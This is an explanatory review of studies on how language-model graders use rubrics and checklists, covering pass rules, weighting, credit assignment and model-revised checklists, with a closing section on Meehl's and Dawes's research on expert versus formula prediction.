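Zhang's judges always had a reference answer. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested splitting judgements into separate checks on work that experts had scored with rubrics: 235 school essays, 596 replies to harmful requests from HarmBench, 48 answers to specialised biology questions, and a set of logs from AI agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software.

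In the simplest of their five methods, the grader got the whole rubric in one call and gave one score. Two others split the judgement. For the biology answers and the agent logs, the grader checked each item on the experts' list in a separate call and scored it 0 or 1, and the scores were added up. For the essays and HarmBench, another model turned the rubric into a small tree of criteria and subcriteria, and an algorithm set their weights. The table gives the average distance from the experts' scores as a percentage of the scale, so lower is better.

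| Work and method | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, one rubric | 13.6 | 13.4 | 12.8 | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Essays, tree of criteria | 18.0 | 13.6 | 14.2 | 15.5 | 16.7 |
| HarmBench, one rubric | 13.3 | 9.8 | 11.4 | 10.5 | 14.6 |
| HarmBench, tree of criteria | 38.7 | 23.5 | 21.8 | 19.6 | 25.1 |
| Biology, one rubric | 26.3 | 12.0 | 15.2 | 13.1 | 17.5 |
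| Biology, separate items | 15.5 | 14.4 | 13.6 | 14.6 | 14.8 |
| Agent logs, one rubric | 6.0 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| Agent logs, separate items | 8.1 | 8.6 | 8.6 | 7.6 | 13.1 |

The single rubric had the lower error in 17 of the 20 comparisons. The three exceptions were the smaller models on the biology answers, where Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3% with the single rubric to 15.5% with separate checks. Those answers had lists of up to 22 items, and Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to handle so many at once. With only 48 biology answers, most of the differences on them could be due to chance, but Haiku's is large enough to take seriously.

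The report's headline figure, a 9 to 25 percentage point reduction in error with the single rubric, compares the single rubric on these models with the same method on weaker graders, GPT-4.1 nano and an older open model called Prometheus. It does not compare the single rubric with splitting.

The results for the tree of criteria are also weaker evidence against splitting than they look. A model wrote the criteria, and the algorithm tuned their weights on artificial examples. With a tree of the size used in the main test, GPT-4.1 mini had an error of about 9% on the artificial essays and 14.2% on real ones. The tuning may have fitted quirks of the artificial essays, or those essays may have been easier to grade. How the separate answers are combined can also matter a great deal. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), changing only the rule that combined a checklist's answers raised the share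 of correct reports passed from 5.6% to 69.4%.

In one of the other two methods, a model rewrote the rubric, and in the other, a program tuned the prompt automatically. The rewriting added an evaluator persona, examples and a set procedure. It hardly changed GPT-4.1's error on the essays, but raised it from 9.8% to 43.6% on HarmBench. Because the rewriting changed several things at once, the persona's share of that increase is unknown.

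Dev and colleagues recommend a single rubric as the default, and separate items for small models or long lists if the designer tests them first. Their results seem to support this, at least for models of this generation. They did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and may handle long rubrics better.

### Which judges and items benefit

If a checklist helps only sometimes, a designer might use it only when the judge seems unsure. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues tested this in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025), using eight judges and six ways of having GPT-4o write the checks. Each judge first graded the work ten times without a checklist, then used one only where its verdicts varied by more than a set amount.

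Selective use of checklists brought a significant improvement in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist type when the judges chose between two replies, but no significant improvement when they scored single replies from 1 to 5. In the pairwise task, six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist, so checklists had some value there, but no single way of writing them was best for every judge. GPT-4o did best with checks that mentioned specific expected content, and worst with checks that a model had revised after criticising its own first draft.

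Furuhashi and colleagues also removed checks one at a time to see which ones helped Qwen2.5-7B. In checklists that had made its scores less like the human ones, about 40% of the items were harmful, meaning that removing them improved agreement. Most of the effects were small, though, and an item that did nothing could appear harmful up to half the time by chance.

The researchers read a sample of the harmful items and found over 85% of them usable. Of these, 77% overlapped with checks that people had written for the same tasks. A sensible check can therefore lower agreement with human scores, and this may be partly because the scores are unreliable. Experts' ratings of single replies correlated with one another at only 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones.

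### Checks built from a judge's own errors

*AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026) describes software that derives checks from the task itself, from contrasts between good and bad answers, from reviewers' comments or from dimensions that experts have defined. In a small trial with checks derived from the task, GPT-5 scored the preferred reply higher in 75 of 100 pairs, lower in 10 and the same in 15. Ties are common because a list of five yes/no questions has only six possible totals. Zhou and Tan didn't compare these results with those of a holistic judge.

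Lee and colleagues did make that comparison, using checks that target a judge's known weaknesses. The judge first compares 1,985 pairs of replies from RewardBench holistically, and its mistakes are collected. It then turns the mistakes into conditional questions, such as which reply is better on a certain quality if the request is of a certain kind. Software sorts the questions into 25 groups and keeps up to ten varied ones from each. For a new pair, the judge picks the relevant groups and answers their questions with A, B or "not applicable", and the reply with more votes wins.

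On 1,000 new pairs, this was less accurate than a holistic verdict for all three judges. Leaving out ties, accuracy fell from 69.8% to 66.3% for Qwen2-VL-7B, from 88.0% to 82.0% for Gemini Flash Lite and from 94.5% to 93.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only the last difference was small enough to be due to chance. Leaving out ties also makes the method look better than it is, because Qwen's votes tied on 21.3% of pairs. If a coin toss settled those, Qwen's deficit would grow from 3.5 points to about 6.3.

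Better questions didn't help a weak judge. When Qwen used questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written, its best accuracy was still 66.3%. This casts doubt on the idea that small questions are easy. A judge that can't identify why a reply is wrong may also be unable to answer a direct question about the fault.

The average also combines large changes in opposite directions. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 91.5% on a set of requests that a model should refuse. Its accuracy fell by 27% of its original value on harmless requests that look dangerous, because the judge applied safety questions where they weren't relevant.

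Lee and colleagues argue that the record of votes justifies a small loss of accuracy because it shows which qualities decided a verdict and where the human labels may be wrong. This is reasonable for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did as well with two questions per group as with ten, but harder to accept for Flash Lite, which lost six points. With ten questions per group, the method also needs about 282 calls per pair, compared with one for a holistic verdict.

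### Whether the judge reads the check

A record of separate answers is useful only if the judge actually responds to each question. Haznitrama and Oh (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, tested this before they chose a judge. Their checklists average 16 yes/no items per translated message and cover meaning, tone and social appropriateness. For longer conversations, they added checks on the conversation as a whole, which can catch problems that no single message shows.

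The researchers ran four tests on three judges. They removed the evidence a check depended on, to see whether the judge still answered yes. They reworded checks without changing the meaning. They reversed checks so that the correct answer switched between yes and no. They also planted a specific error in a translation, to see whether the judge would find it without changing its other answers.

| Judge | Answers changed by rewording | Accuracy lost under reversal | Planted errors found |
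|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.2% | 6.1 points | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0% | 23.7 points | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.7% | 58.0 points | 81% |

All three judges passed the missing-evidence test, and rewording hardly affected them. But when Haznitrama and Oh reversed the checks, DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy fell from 96.6% to 38.6%. A judge that repeated all its old answers would have scored about 3%, and one that followed the reversal perfectly would have stayed near 97%. DeepSeek's score is consistent with repeating its old answer on roughly six checks in ten.

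DeepSeek found as many planted errors as Gemini, so it could recognise translation faults when the checks had their normal wording. It seems to struggle with questions where "yes" means failure, much as Claude Haiku 4.5 did with the negative criterion in HealthBench. Writing every check so that "yes" means success, as Haznitrama and Oh did, avoids much of this problem. They still rejected DeepSeek as their main judge, which was sensible, because a judge that tends to answer "yes" regardless of the question is hard to trust with any checklist.

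Answers from Gemini, the paper's chosen judge, matched those of native speakers on 75.4% of checks, with a kappa of 0.40. GPT-5.4's matched on 69.2%, with a kappa of 0.33. The speakers saw the translation but not the original message, so some of the disagreement may arise because they couldn't compare the two. The speakers didn't agree with each other much more often, averaging 69–77% in the three languages for which the paper reports these rates.

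## Experiments on checklists with a fixed pass rule

After a judge answers every check, a rule turns the answers into a verdict. This rule is usually a few lines of code, and changing it can alter the results more than rewording the checks or replacing the judge.

### What the common rules do

The strictest common rule passes an answer only if every check passes. A looser one allows one failure. A third adds up the weights of the checks that pass and compares the total with a threshold. *AsymmetryZero* (2026), a framework for turning experts' preferences into automated tests, uses this rule:

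score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ, and the answer passes if the score is at least τ.

Here v is 1 for a check that passes and 0 for one that fails, w is the check's weight and τ is the threshold. If the weights add up to 1, an answer passes as long as its failed checks have a combined weight of no more than 1 − τ. With a threshold of 0.8, it can fail two checks that weigh 0.1 each but not one that weighs 0.3, so the heavier check is compulsory even if the designer didn't intend that. Research on human prediction has found equal weights hard to beat. With ten equally weighted checks, a threshold of 0.9 allows at most one failure.

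Each rule trades false failures (good answers that fail) against false passes (bad answers that pass). Suppose ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of good answers, independently of one another. If all ten must pass, the share of good answers that pass is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

Allowing one failure adds the cases where exactly one check fails:

0.95¹⁰ + 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.91.

Suppose a bad answer has a single flaw, any check that covers the flaw catches it 90% of the time, and the other checks behave as they do on good answers.

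| Rule | Good answers passed | Bad answers passed, one check covers the flaw | Bad answers passed, two checks cover the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten must pass | 60% | 6% | 1% |
| One failure allowed | 91% | 66% | 13% |

Allowing one failure passes most good answers, but it also passes two-thirds of bad ones when only one check covers the flaw. Allowing one failure is much safer when two checks cover each serious flaw. In practice, checks often wrongly fail the same answers, in which case the strict rule, which allows no failures, passes more than 60% of good answers.

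*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 programming tasks, combines a weighted sum with two kinds of exception. If an essential check fails, the score is capped below full marks. For example, with a cap of 0.60, work that would otherwise earn 0.85 gets 0.60. If a precondition fails, such as leaving the project's own tests untouched, the score is 0.

With partial credit, four of the seven models tested scored between 32% and 40%, and one was clearly ahead of the other three. All four would have scored between 1% and 4% without it. Code did nearly all the grading, so this is evidence about the rule and not about model judges.

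Whether partial credit is suitable depends on the task. *PPT-Eval* (2026), which tests AI agents on PowerPoint tasks, dropped a rule that gave no credit until all the critical checks passed, because agents often made real progress and still got no credit. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), which tests agents on web searches, gives no credit for an item that meets only some of the user's criteria, since such an item is usually useless.

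A smaller choice, how to count criteria the judge can't assess, can also change a verdict. The software by Rao and Callison-Burch lets a judge reply that it can't assess a criterion and leaves the scoring of that reply to the designer. If an answer meets eight of ten equally weighted criteria, fails one and leaves one unassessable, it scores 0.89 (8/9) when the program skips the unassessable criterion and 0.80 when the program counts it as zero. With a pass threshold of 0.85, the answer would pass only if the criterion were skipped.

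### Hand-written checks against generated ones

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) separately varied a checklist's content, its presentation, the pass rule and the judge. Their main task imitates a security review, in which a judge compares a report on a company's cloud accounts with an inventory of those accounts. The researchers built 12 artificial environments and planted two weaknesses in each. In one environment, anyone on the internet can read the payroll files, and the account that holds them keeps no access logs.

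Each environment had two correct reports and four with a single flaw: a missed weakness, an invented weakness, a weakness attributed to the wrong account, or an exaggerated impact. That made 24 correct and 48 flawed reports. The researchers wrote six checks per environment by hand, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote another 12 from the inventory. A judge then applied each set as a yes/no checklist, as a single paragraph, and as a list of points to score from 1 to 5. With the scored list, a report passed only if every point scored at least 4. The table shows the share of correct reports that passed with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge.

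| Checks | Yes/no checklist | One paragraph | Scores from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six hand-written | 95.8% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Twelve generated | 4.2% | 4.2% | 8.3% |

Both sets caught every flawed report in all three formats. Changing the judge to Claude Haiku 5.5 or Claude Opus 5.5 made little difference either. Across the three judges, the hand-written checklist passed 95.8–100% of correct reports and the generated one passed 0–4.2%. Across all the rubrics in the experiment, the pass rate for correct reports ranged from about 2% to 100%.

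The generated checks were stricter because they required things that a correct report didn't need. For example, one required a recommendation to make the payroll files private, although the reports only had to describe the weaknesses. Nearly every correct report fails a check like this, and under the strict rule, failing one check is enough to fail the whole report.

This is weak evidence that people write better checks than models do. The researchers wrote their checks knowing which two weaknesses they had planted and what a correct report had to contain. Opus saw only the inventory and a short description of the task, and wasn't told that recommendations were optional. A person with the same instructions might have required them too. The experiment does show how much damage a few unnecessary requirements can do, and that switching to a different judge from the same family doesn't fix the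 problem.

The content of the checks mattered much more than their number. Two hand-written checks caught 52.1% of flawed reports and six caught 100%, while both sets passed 95.8% of correct reports. The first four generated checks alone passed only 20.8% of correct reports.

The judges did differ when the rubric was vague. In one condition they rated each report from 1 to 5 on groundedness, completeness and actionability, and a report passed only if it scored 5 on all three. Haiku passed 12.5% of correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. With no rubric, every judge passed every correct report, but Sonnet also passed every report that had missed a weakness, and Opus passed 75% of them. These differences between judges fit the large differences in severity that Sunkavalli found among essay graders, who had to place each essay on a wide scale. All three judges were Claude models, so specific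 checks might not bring models from different companies as close together.

### Relaxing the rule

Asgari and colleagues then tested the pass rule on a larger set of 36 correct and 72 flawed reports, using another generated checklist with about eight checks per environment. When every check had to pass, 5.6% of correct reports passed. Allowing one failed check raised this to 69.4%, using the same answers from the judge. When a model instead reworded the checks over three rounds, the rate stayed at 5.6%.

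Relaxing the rule is a poor remedy when the checks are good, though. In the payroll environment, the hand-written checklist caught five of the six flawed reports. Four of those five failed only one check, so the checklist would have caught only one flawed report if the rule had allowed one failure. Deleting the unnecessary checks is a better fix if the designer can identify them.

A designer may not notice the problem, because people often build test sets by planting faults in good work, so most of the items are flawed. The generated checklist caught 98.6% of flawed reports and passed 5.6% of correct ones. On a set that is 90% flawed, its accuracy is

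0.9 × 98.6% + 0.1 × 5.6% ≈ 89%,

which looks respectable. On a balanced set it is 52%, about the same as tossing a coin. It is therefore better to report the two rates separately.

### When the same checks work better as a paragraph

The researchers repeated the test on RAGTruth, a collection of AI-written answers and news summaries in which human annotators marked statements that the source doesn't support. They used 160 responses, half of them faithful to the source, and ten general checks that Opus had ranked by importance.

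| Rubric | Faithful responses passed | Unfaithful responses caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| First 3 checks | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| First 6 checks | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| All 10 checks | 41.2% | 95.0% |

Going from three checks to ten lowered the share of faithful responses that passed by 36 points, with almost no benefit. Much of the drop came from a check against conclusions that go beyond what the source directly supports. Just over half of the 40 faithful answers to questions failed this check. For example, one question was why the company Oracle has two chief executives. A faithful answer said that its founder had stepped down and named the two who replaced him, but the judge marked this as an unsupported inference.

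Given the same ten checks as one paragraph, the judge passed 75.0% of faithful responses. With no fixed rule to apply, it could treat a borderline inference as too minor to fail the answer. The paragraph format made no difference on the cloud reports, probably because a missing recommendation is obvious and leaves little room for discretion.

A paragraph is therefore worth testing in place of a checklist when the checks describe matters of degree. But using one means the designer gives up the fixed pass rule and cannot tell which check caused a failure.

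Adding checks had a milder effect on a third dataset, SummEdits, in which people had labelled summaries of conversations as consistent or inconsistent. With ten checks, the grader passed 76.7% of consistent summaries, compared with 91.1% without a rubric, and caught 83.6% of inconsistent ones, up from 76.0%.

### How much credit each check deserves

To find which checks are harmful, Asgari and colleagues use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the contributors. It adds the contributors one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each one its average effect on the result. Counting how often each check fails an answer isn't enough to find the harmful ones, because several checks may catch the same flaw.

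A checklist for the earlier question about ice might have three checks: the answer gives the lower density, describes the arrangement of the molecules, and names hydrogen bonds. The third is more than the teacher wanted. A pupil who writes only that ice is less dense than water passes the first check and fails the other two.

Start with no checks, so the answer passes, and add the three in a random order. The verdict changes to a fail as soon as either the arrangement check or the hydrogen-bond check arrives. There are six possible orders, and each of these two comes before the other in three of them, so each gets half the credit. The density check never changes the verdict and gets none. In general, if k checks fail an answer, each of them is first among the k in 1/k of the orders. The credit for failing an answer is therefore divided equally among the checks that failed it:

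credit = 1/k for each check that failed the answer, and 0 for the others.

For a bad answer this is credit for a catch, and for a good one it is blame for a false failure. Here are four invented answers:

| Answer | Quality | Density | Arrangement | Hydrogen bonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the lattice and hydrogen bonds but not density | poor | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives only density | poor | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
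| "Because it is cold" | poor | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **Total credit** | | **1.33** | **0.83** | **0.83** |
| Gives density and the lattice | good | 0 | 0 | 1 (blame) |

The credits add up to 3, the number of poor answers caught, and the blame adds up to 1, the number of good answers failed. Only the density check catches the first answer, so the teacher should keep that check. Without the hydrogen-bond check, the checklist would still catch the same three poor answers, and the good answer would pass.

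Deleting only the arrangement check would also lose nothing, because the hydrogen-bond check fails the same answers. Deleting both would let the second answer pass, so the teacher has to recalculate after each change. A check can also have no credit only because none of the labelled answers has the flaw it is meant to catch. The simple formula holds only when an answer must pass every check.

### When models revise their own checklists

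Asgari and colleagues tried to improve the checklist for the cloud task by having three Claude models review it for gaps and ambiguities over four rounds. The models saw the inventories and the current checks but no labelled reports.

When Opus revised the hand-written checks, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97.2% to 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another. Haiku's revision also reduced it to 5.6%, and Sonnet's reduced it to 63.9%. The models had mostly added requirements for advice on fixing the weaknesses. When Opus had to keep the number of checks the same, the rate still fell to 72.2%.

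For a second starting checklist, Opus revised the generated draft once after seeing 36 reports marked pass or fail. This raised the share of correct reports passed from 5.6% to about 83%. Those 36 reports were part of the test set, but the rate was still 75% on the eight environments without labelled examples. The revision made recommendations optional and added an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the inventory.

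To test that question, the researchers used a second version of each inventory with one extra weakness and a report that missed it. Opus had seen the extra weaknesses for the four environments with labelled examples, but not for the other eight. The label-taught checklist caught all 12 omissions. After four rounds of review by Opus, the checklist caught 25.0% in one run and 8.3% in the other, because Opus had deleted the open question as vague. Sonnet replaced the question with a closed list of expected items, which also reduced the rate to 25.0%.

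The credit calculation shows that these were bad deletions, because 78 of the 186 checks the reviewers deleted across all runs had a unique catch and only two had failed any correct report. Having the model write its own test reports didn't help either. The judge's verdicts matched the model's intended ones on at least 71 of 72 test reports, but the checklist still failed 94% of correct reports. The model had written advice into its "correct" test reports, so the tests contained the same mistake as the checks.

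The same thing happened on the human-labelled data. On RAGTruth, learning from labels raised the share of faithful responses passed from 42.9% to 71.4%, and one round of self-review lowered it to 46.4%. On SummEdits, one round of self-review lowered the share of consistent summaries passed from 78.4% to 54.9%.

The instructions probably encouraged some of this, since they told the reviewer to look for flaws that no check would catch. When Opus could only delete or merge checks, results stayed at least as good as before on the cloud task but fell by about 8 points on SummEdits. Han and Kim similarly found that when a model rewrote a rubric without adding requirements, the rubric's agreement with people barely changed.

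Asgari and colleagues also tried screening each revision. The best method froze the checks that came from people or labels, blocked the deletion of any check that caught something the others missed, and rejected new checks that failed correct work. On the cloud task, it kept nine of ten series of revisions within five points of their starting quality. The credit rules alone weren't enough to protect the open question, because only one report in each environment showed the question's value.

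### Revision that works without human labels

Two other papers report that models can improve rubrics without human labels. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) gives the reviewing model answers from a strong model and a weak one as outside evidence. Software removes a criterion if the weak model's answers pass it clearly more often than the strong model's. The researchers then scored answers from eight other models with the revised rubrics and with expert-written ones, and compared the two rankings. The average rank correlation rose from 0.364 to 0.408 after one round of revision and to 0.428 after two.

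In *GenRubric*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model to write rubrics by comparing several rubrics for the same question. A rubric earns a higher reward if an answer written to satisfy it also scores well under the others. Their 8-billion-parameter model reached a rank correlation of 0.453 with expert rubrics, slightly above GPT-5.2's 0.434. Some of this performance may come from an earlier training stage, in which the model learned from about 207,000 example rubrics.

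These results don't contradict the drift that Asgari and colleagues found, because different faults affect rankings and pass rates. If a model adds a requirement that no answer meets, every score falls by a similar amount and the ranking stays the same, but if answers must meet every requirement to pass, they all fail. A developer who only ranks models could use either method, but an overseer with a pass rule needs labelled examples of acceptable work.

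### A locked checklist, quoted evidence and calibration

RULERS, the method in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* by Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), replaces the fixed pass rule with one fitted to human scores. It combines prompting and code in three stages:

| Stage | What the model does when prompted | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Turns the human rubric into 20 checks grouped by trait | Locks the checklist and gives it a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text |
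| Grading | Answers each check 0 (absent), 1 (partial) or 2 (clear) and quotes evidence | Splits the text into numbered sentences, confirms that the quotes appear in it and averages the answers for each trait |
| Calibration | Nothing | Fits a formula to 200 human-scored examples and applies it to new work |

If a trait has five checks and the answers are 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the total is 6 out of 10. On a scale of 1 to 6, that becomes 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4. The calibration stage combines the trait scores with a few other signals in a regression. It then adjusts the results so that their distribution matches that of the human scores.

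Hong and colleagues tested RULERS on two collections of essays, on summaries (SummHF) and on short texts generated from data (WebNLG). They also removed one part at a time. These are the weighted kappas with human scores when GPT-4o-mini was the judge:

| Version | ASAP 2.0 essays | DREsS essays | SummHF | WebNLG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One holistic score | 0.458 | 0.240 | 0.328 | 0.492 |
| One holistic score, calibrated | 0.541 | 0.345 | 0.366 | 0.561 |
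| Full RULERS | 0.708 | 0.529 | 0.398 | 0.614 |
| Without the locked checklist | 0.677 | 0.506 | 0.341 | 0.548 |
| Without quoted evidence | 0.683 | 0.509 | 0.374 | 0.561 |
| Without matching the distribution | 0.657 | 0.491 | 0.340 | 0.504 |

Removing any part lowered agreement on all four datasets. Removing the distribution matching lowered it most, though on SummHF removing the lock lowered it equally. The consistent direction of these losses is more convincing than any single figure, because many of the losses are small compared with their uncertainty. On the ASAP essays, for example, they were 0.02 to 0.05, with standard errors of 0.04 to 0.06 for the reduced versions.

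Calibration explains a good part of the overall gain. On SummHF and WebNLG, calibrating a single holistic score closed more than half of the gap to RULERS. With only 100 human-scored examples, the calibrated holistic score did slightly better than RULERS on SummHF, at 0.374 against 0.339.

On the essays, RULERS kept a large lead over the calibrated holistic score, but the comparison favours RULERS. In Hong and colleagues' worked example, RULERS' regression also receives the essay's length and the judge's confidence, while the holistic baseline supplies only its final score. Longer essays often get higher marks, so some of the lead may come from length rather than the checklist. A fairer test would give the baseline the same extra information.

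The code can confirm only that a quoted sentence is in the essay, and the model decides whether that sentence supports the score. RULERS also uses a persona, as its grading prompt opens by calling the model "a strict evidence-based judge". None of the reduced versions removes that line, so its effect is unknown.

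## Studies of human experts against statistical rules

The idea of letting a fixed rule give the final verdict is much older than language models. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of studies that compared experts' predictions with those from formulas for the same human outcomes, such as how patients would respond to treatment. Researchers have repeated the comparison many times since, and the formulas have usually predicted at least as well as the experts.

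### Collecting information and combining it

Meehl separated collecting information, for example by interviewing a patient or giving a test, from combining it into a prediction. Experts tend to do these two jobs together, but a person can do either one by judgement or by a fixed procedure. For example, a clinician can express an impression from an interview as a number and put it into a formula, or read a page of test scores and form an opinion.

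Meehl compared ways of combining information after it has been collected. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, call the combination clinical when a person does it by informal thought or discussion, and mechanical when an equation or another fixed procedure does it. In these terms, a grader that gives a holistic judgement combines information clinically, while a checklist with a decision rule combines it mechanically. With a checklist, the model still collects the information by judgement when it answers each check.

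Dawes (1979) concluded in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that experts are much better at choosing and coding information than at combining it. He described a study by Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. The doctors coded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had coded did predict survival time.

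### How often the formula wins

Meehl had only about 20 comparisons in 1954. Grove and colleagues (2000) collected 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour, and found that mechanical combination was about 10% more accurate on average than clinicians' judgment. Depending on the analysis, the formula did substantially better in 33–47% of studies and the clinician in 6–16%. In the rest they were about equal. Meehl put the clinicians' share lower, at no more than 5%, in a 1996 preface quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

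Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) looked only at predictions by mental health practitioners. They found 67 studies from 56 years of research, with 92 comparisons between practitioners and statistical formulas. The formulas were somewhat more accurate overall, and 13% more accurate in the 48 comparisons from the most rigorous studies. The size of the advantage varied with the kind of prediction, the setting, the type of formula and the amount of information available.

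Formulas show their largest advantage over experts in hiring and admissions. Kuncel and colleagues (2013) compared formulas with experts who combined the same kinds of data about candidates, such as test scores and interview ratings. Predictions of job performance correlated at 0.44 with actual performance when a formula combined the data, and at 0.28 when experts did. The experts were less accurate than the formulas even when they knew the job and the organisation well.

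The average advantage of formulas over experts is therefore modest in clinical work and larger in selection, and many comparisons end in a tie. When the two tie, the formula is still preferable in practice because it costs less to run and anyone can check its calculations.

### A formula built from the expert's own judgements

Fitting a formula usually requires a record of past outcomes. In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked whether a formula could help without one. He used ratings that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from least to most psychotic, using only 11 scores from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Other clinicians had already diagnosed the patients as psychotic or neurotic.

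For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear regression that predicted the psychologist's ratings from the 11 scores, without using the true diagnoses. He then applied the regression's weights to the patients' scores and compared the results with the diagnoses.

| Method | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Linear model of the typical psychologist | 0.31 |
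| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Linear model of the average rating | 0.33 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Formula that adds three scores and subtracts two | 0.44 |
| Regression fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |

When Goldberg fitted and tested the models on the same patients, they were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated in 25 of the 29 cases, or 86%. When he fitted them on a seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were more accurate in 79% of the comparisons, so their advantage didn't come only from being tested on the patients used to fit them.

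Goldberg's explanation is that people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted clinician may rate the same profile differently on different days, and these fluctuations can only reduce accuracy. The regression keeps the clinician's typical weights and removes the fluctuations.

Averaging the 29 psychologists' ratings also removes most of the fluctuations, which is why a model of the average rating brought no further improvement. The average rating beat the typical model of a single psychologist, 0.35 to 0.31, so averaging was the better method here for someone with access to many judges.

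### Equal weights and random weights

Goldberg's result might mean that the psychologists had good weights but applied them badly. To test this, Dawes compared models of the judges with formulas whose weights he and Corrigan had drawn at random. They fixed only the direction of each cue (a piece of information that a judge uses), so that higher college grades, for example, always counted in an applicant's favour. Before applying the weights, they put all the cues on the same scale, since adding a test score of 700 to a grade average of 3.5 would make no sense.

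The table shows the average correlation with the true outcome in each study. The second and third rows use the same 90 students at the University of Illinois. The judges were other Illinois students in the second row and students from Oregon in the third.

| Prediction | Judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
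| Students' grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Students' grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Values of ellipses in an experiment | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights overall, and equal weights did better in all five rows. The experts helped mostly by knowing which cues mattered and in which direction. Their views on how much each cue mattered added little.

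The best possible weights were fitted to the same cases used to test them, so they look better than they would in practice. In the fourth row, a regression tested on new students had a correlation of 0.38, below the 0.48 for equal weights. Dawes estimates that a regression needs 15 to 20 cases per cue before it reliably beats equal weights. The fourth row is also the weakest evidence against the judges, because only 23 of the 111 students had usable admissions ratings.

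The ellipses are a stricter test of simple addition because their true values weren't a weighted sum of size, shape and shade. The experimenters multiplied these cues in pairs and added the products. An equally weighted sum of the cues still had a correlation of 0.97 with the true values, because every cue affected the value in the same direction.

Dawes also describes a case where no outcome data could have settled the weights. In the 1970s the Denver police wanted a new type of bullet, which opponents said would cause worse injuries. Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and had ballistics experts rate each bullet on those criteria without deciding which was best. The policymakers couldn't agree on the weights, so the researchers weighted the criteria equally. They found a bullet that was better at stopping an attacker and less likely to cause serious injury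 than the one in use, and the city adopted it. A designer can likewise set the weights and leave the grader to rate each criterion.

### An example with three cues

Suppose a university predicts students' later success from a test score, college grades and letters of recommendation. These three cues are unrelated to one another and on the same scale, with 0 as the average. The best weights are 3, 2 and 1, and the resulting predictions have a correlation of 0.50 with success.

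| Applicant | Test | Grades | Letters | Best weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Cleo | −1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 |

Equal weights put Ben ahead of Ana, who were close under the best weights, and both formulas put Cleo last. Over many applicants, the correlation between two formulas with weights a and b is

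(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃) / (√(a₁² + a₂² + a₃²) × √(b₁² + b₂² + b₃²)).

For the best and equal weights, this is 6 / (√14 × √3) ≈ 0.93. The equal-weight formula's correlation with success is then 0.93 × 0.50 ≈ 0.46. The same calculation shows which mistakes are serious:

| Method | Correlation with the best formula | Correlation with success |
|---|---|---|
| Best weights | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Equal weights | 0.93 | 0.46 |
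| Expert with the best weights, applied inconsistently | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Weights in reverse order (1, 2, 3) | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Equal weights, with three irrelevant cues added | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Equal weights, with the test score counted the wrong way | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Equal weights predict better than an expert who knows the best weights but applies them with the random variation assumed here. Adding irrelevant cues does more harm than using equal weights, and counting the most important cue in the wrong direction makes the prediction worthless. For a designer, choosing which checks to include therefore matters more than deciding whether one deserves a weight of 2 or 3.

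### Knowledge, consistency and predictability

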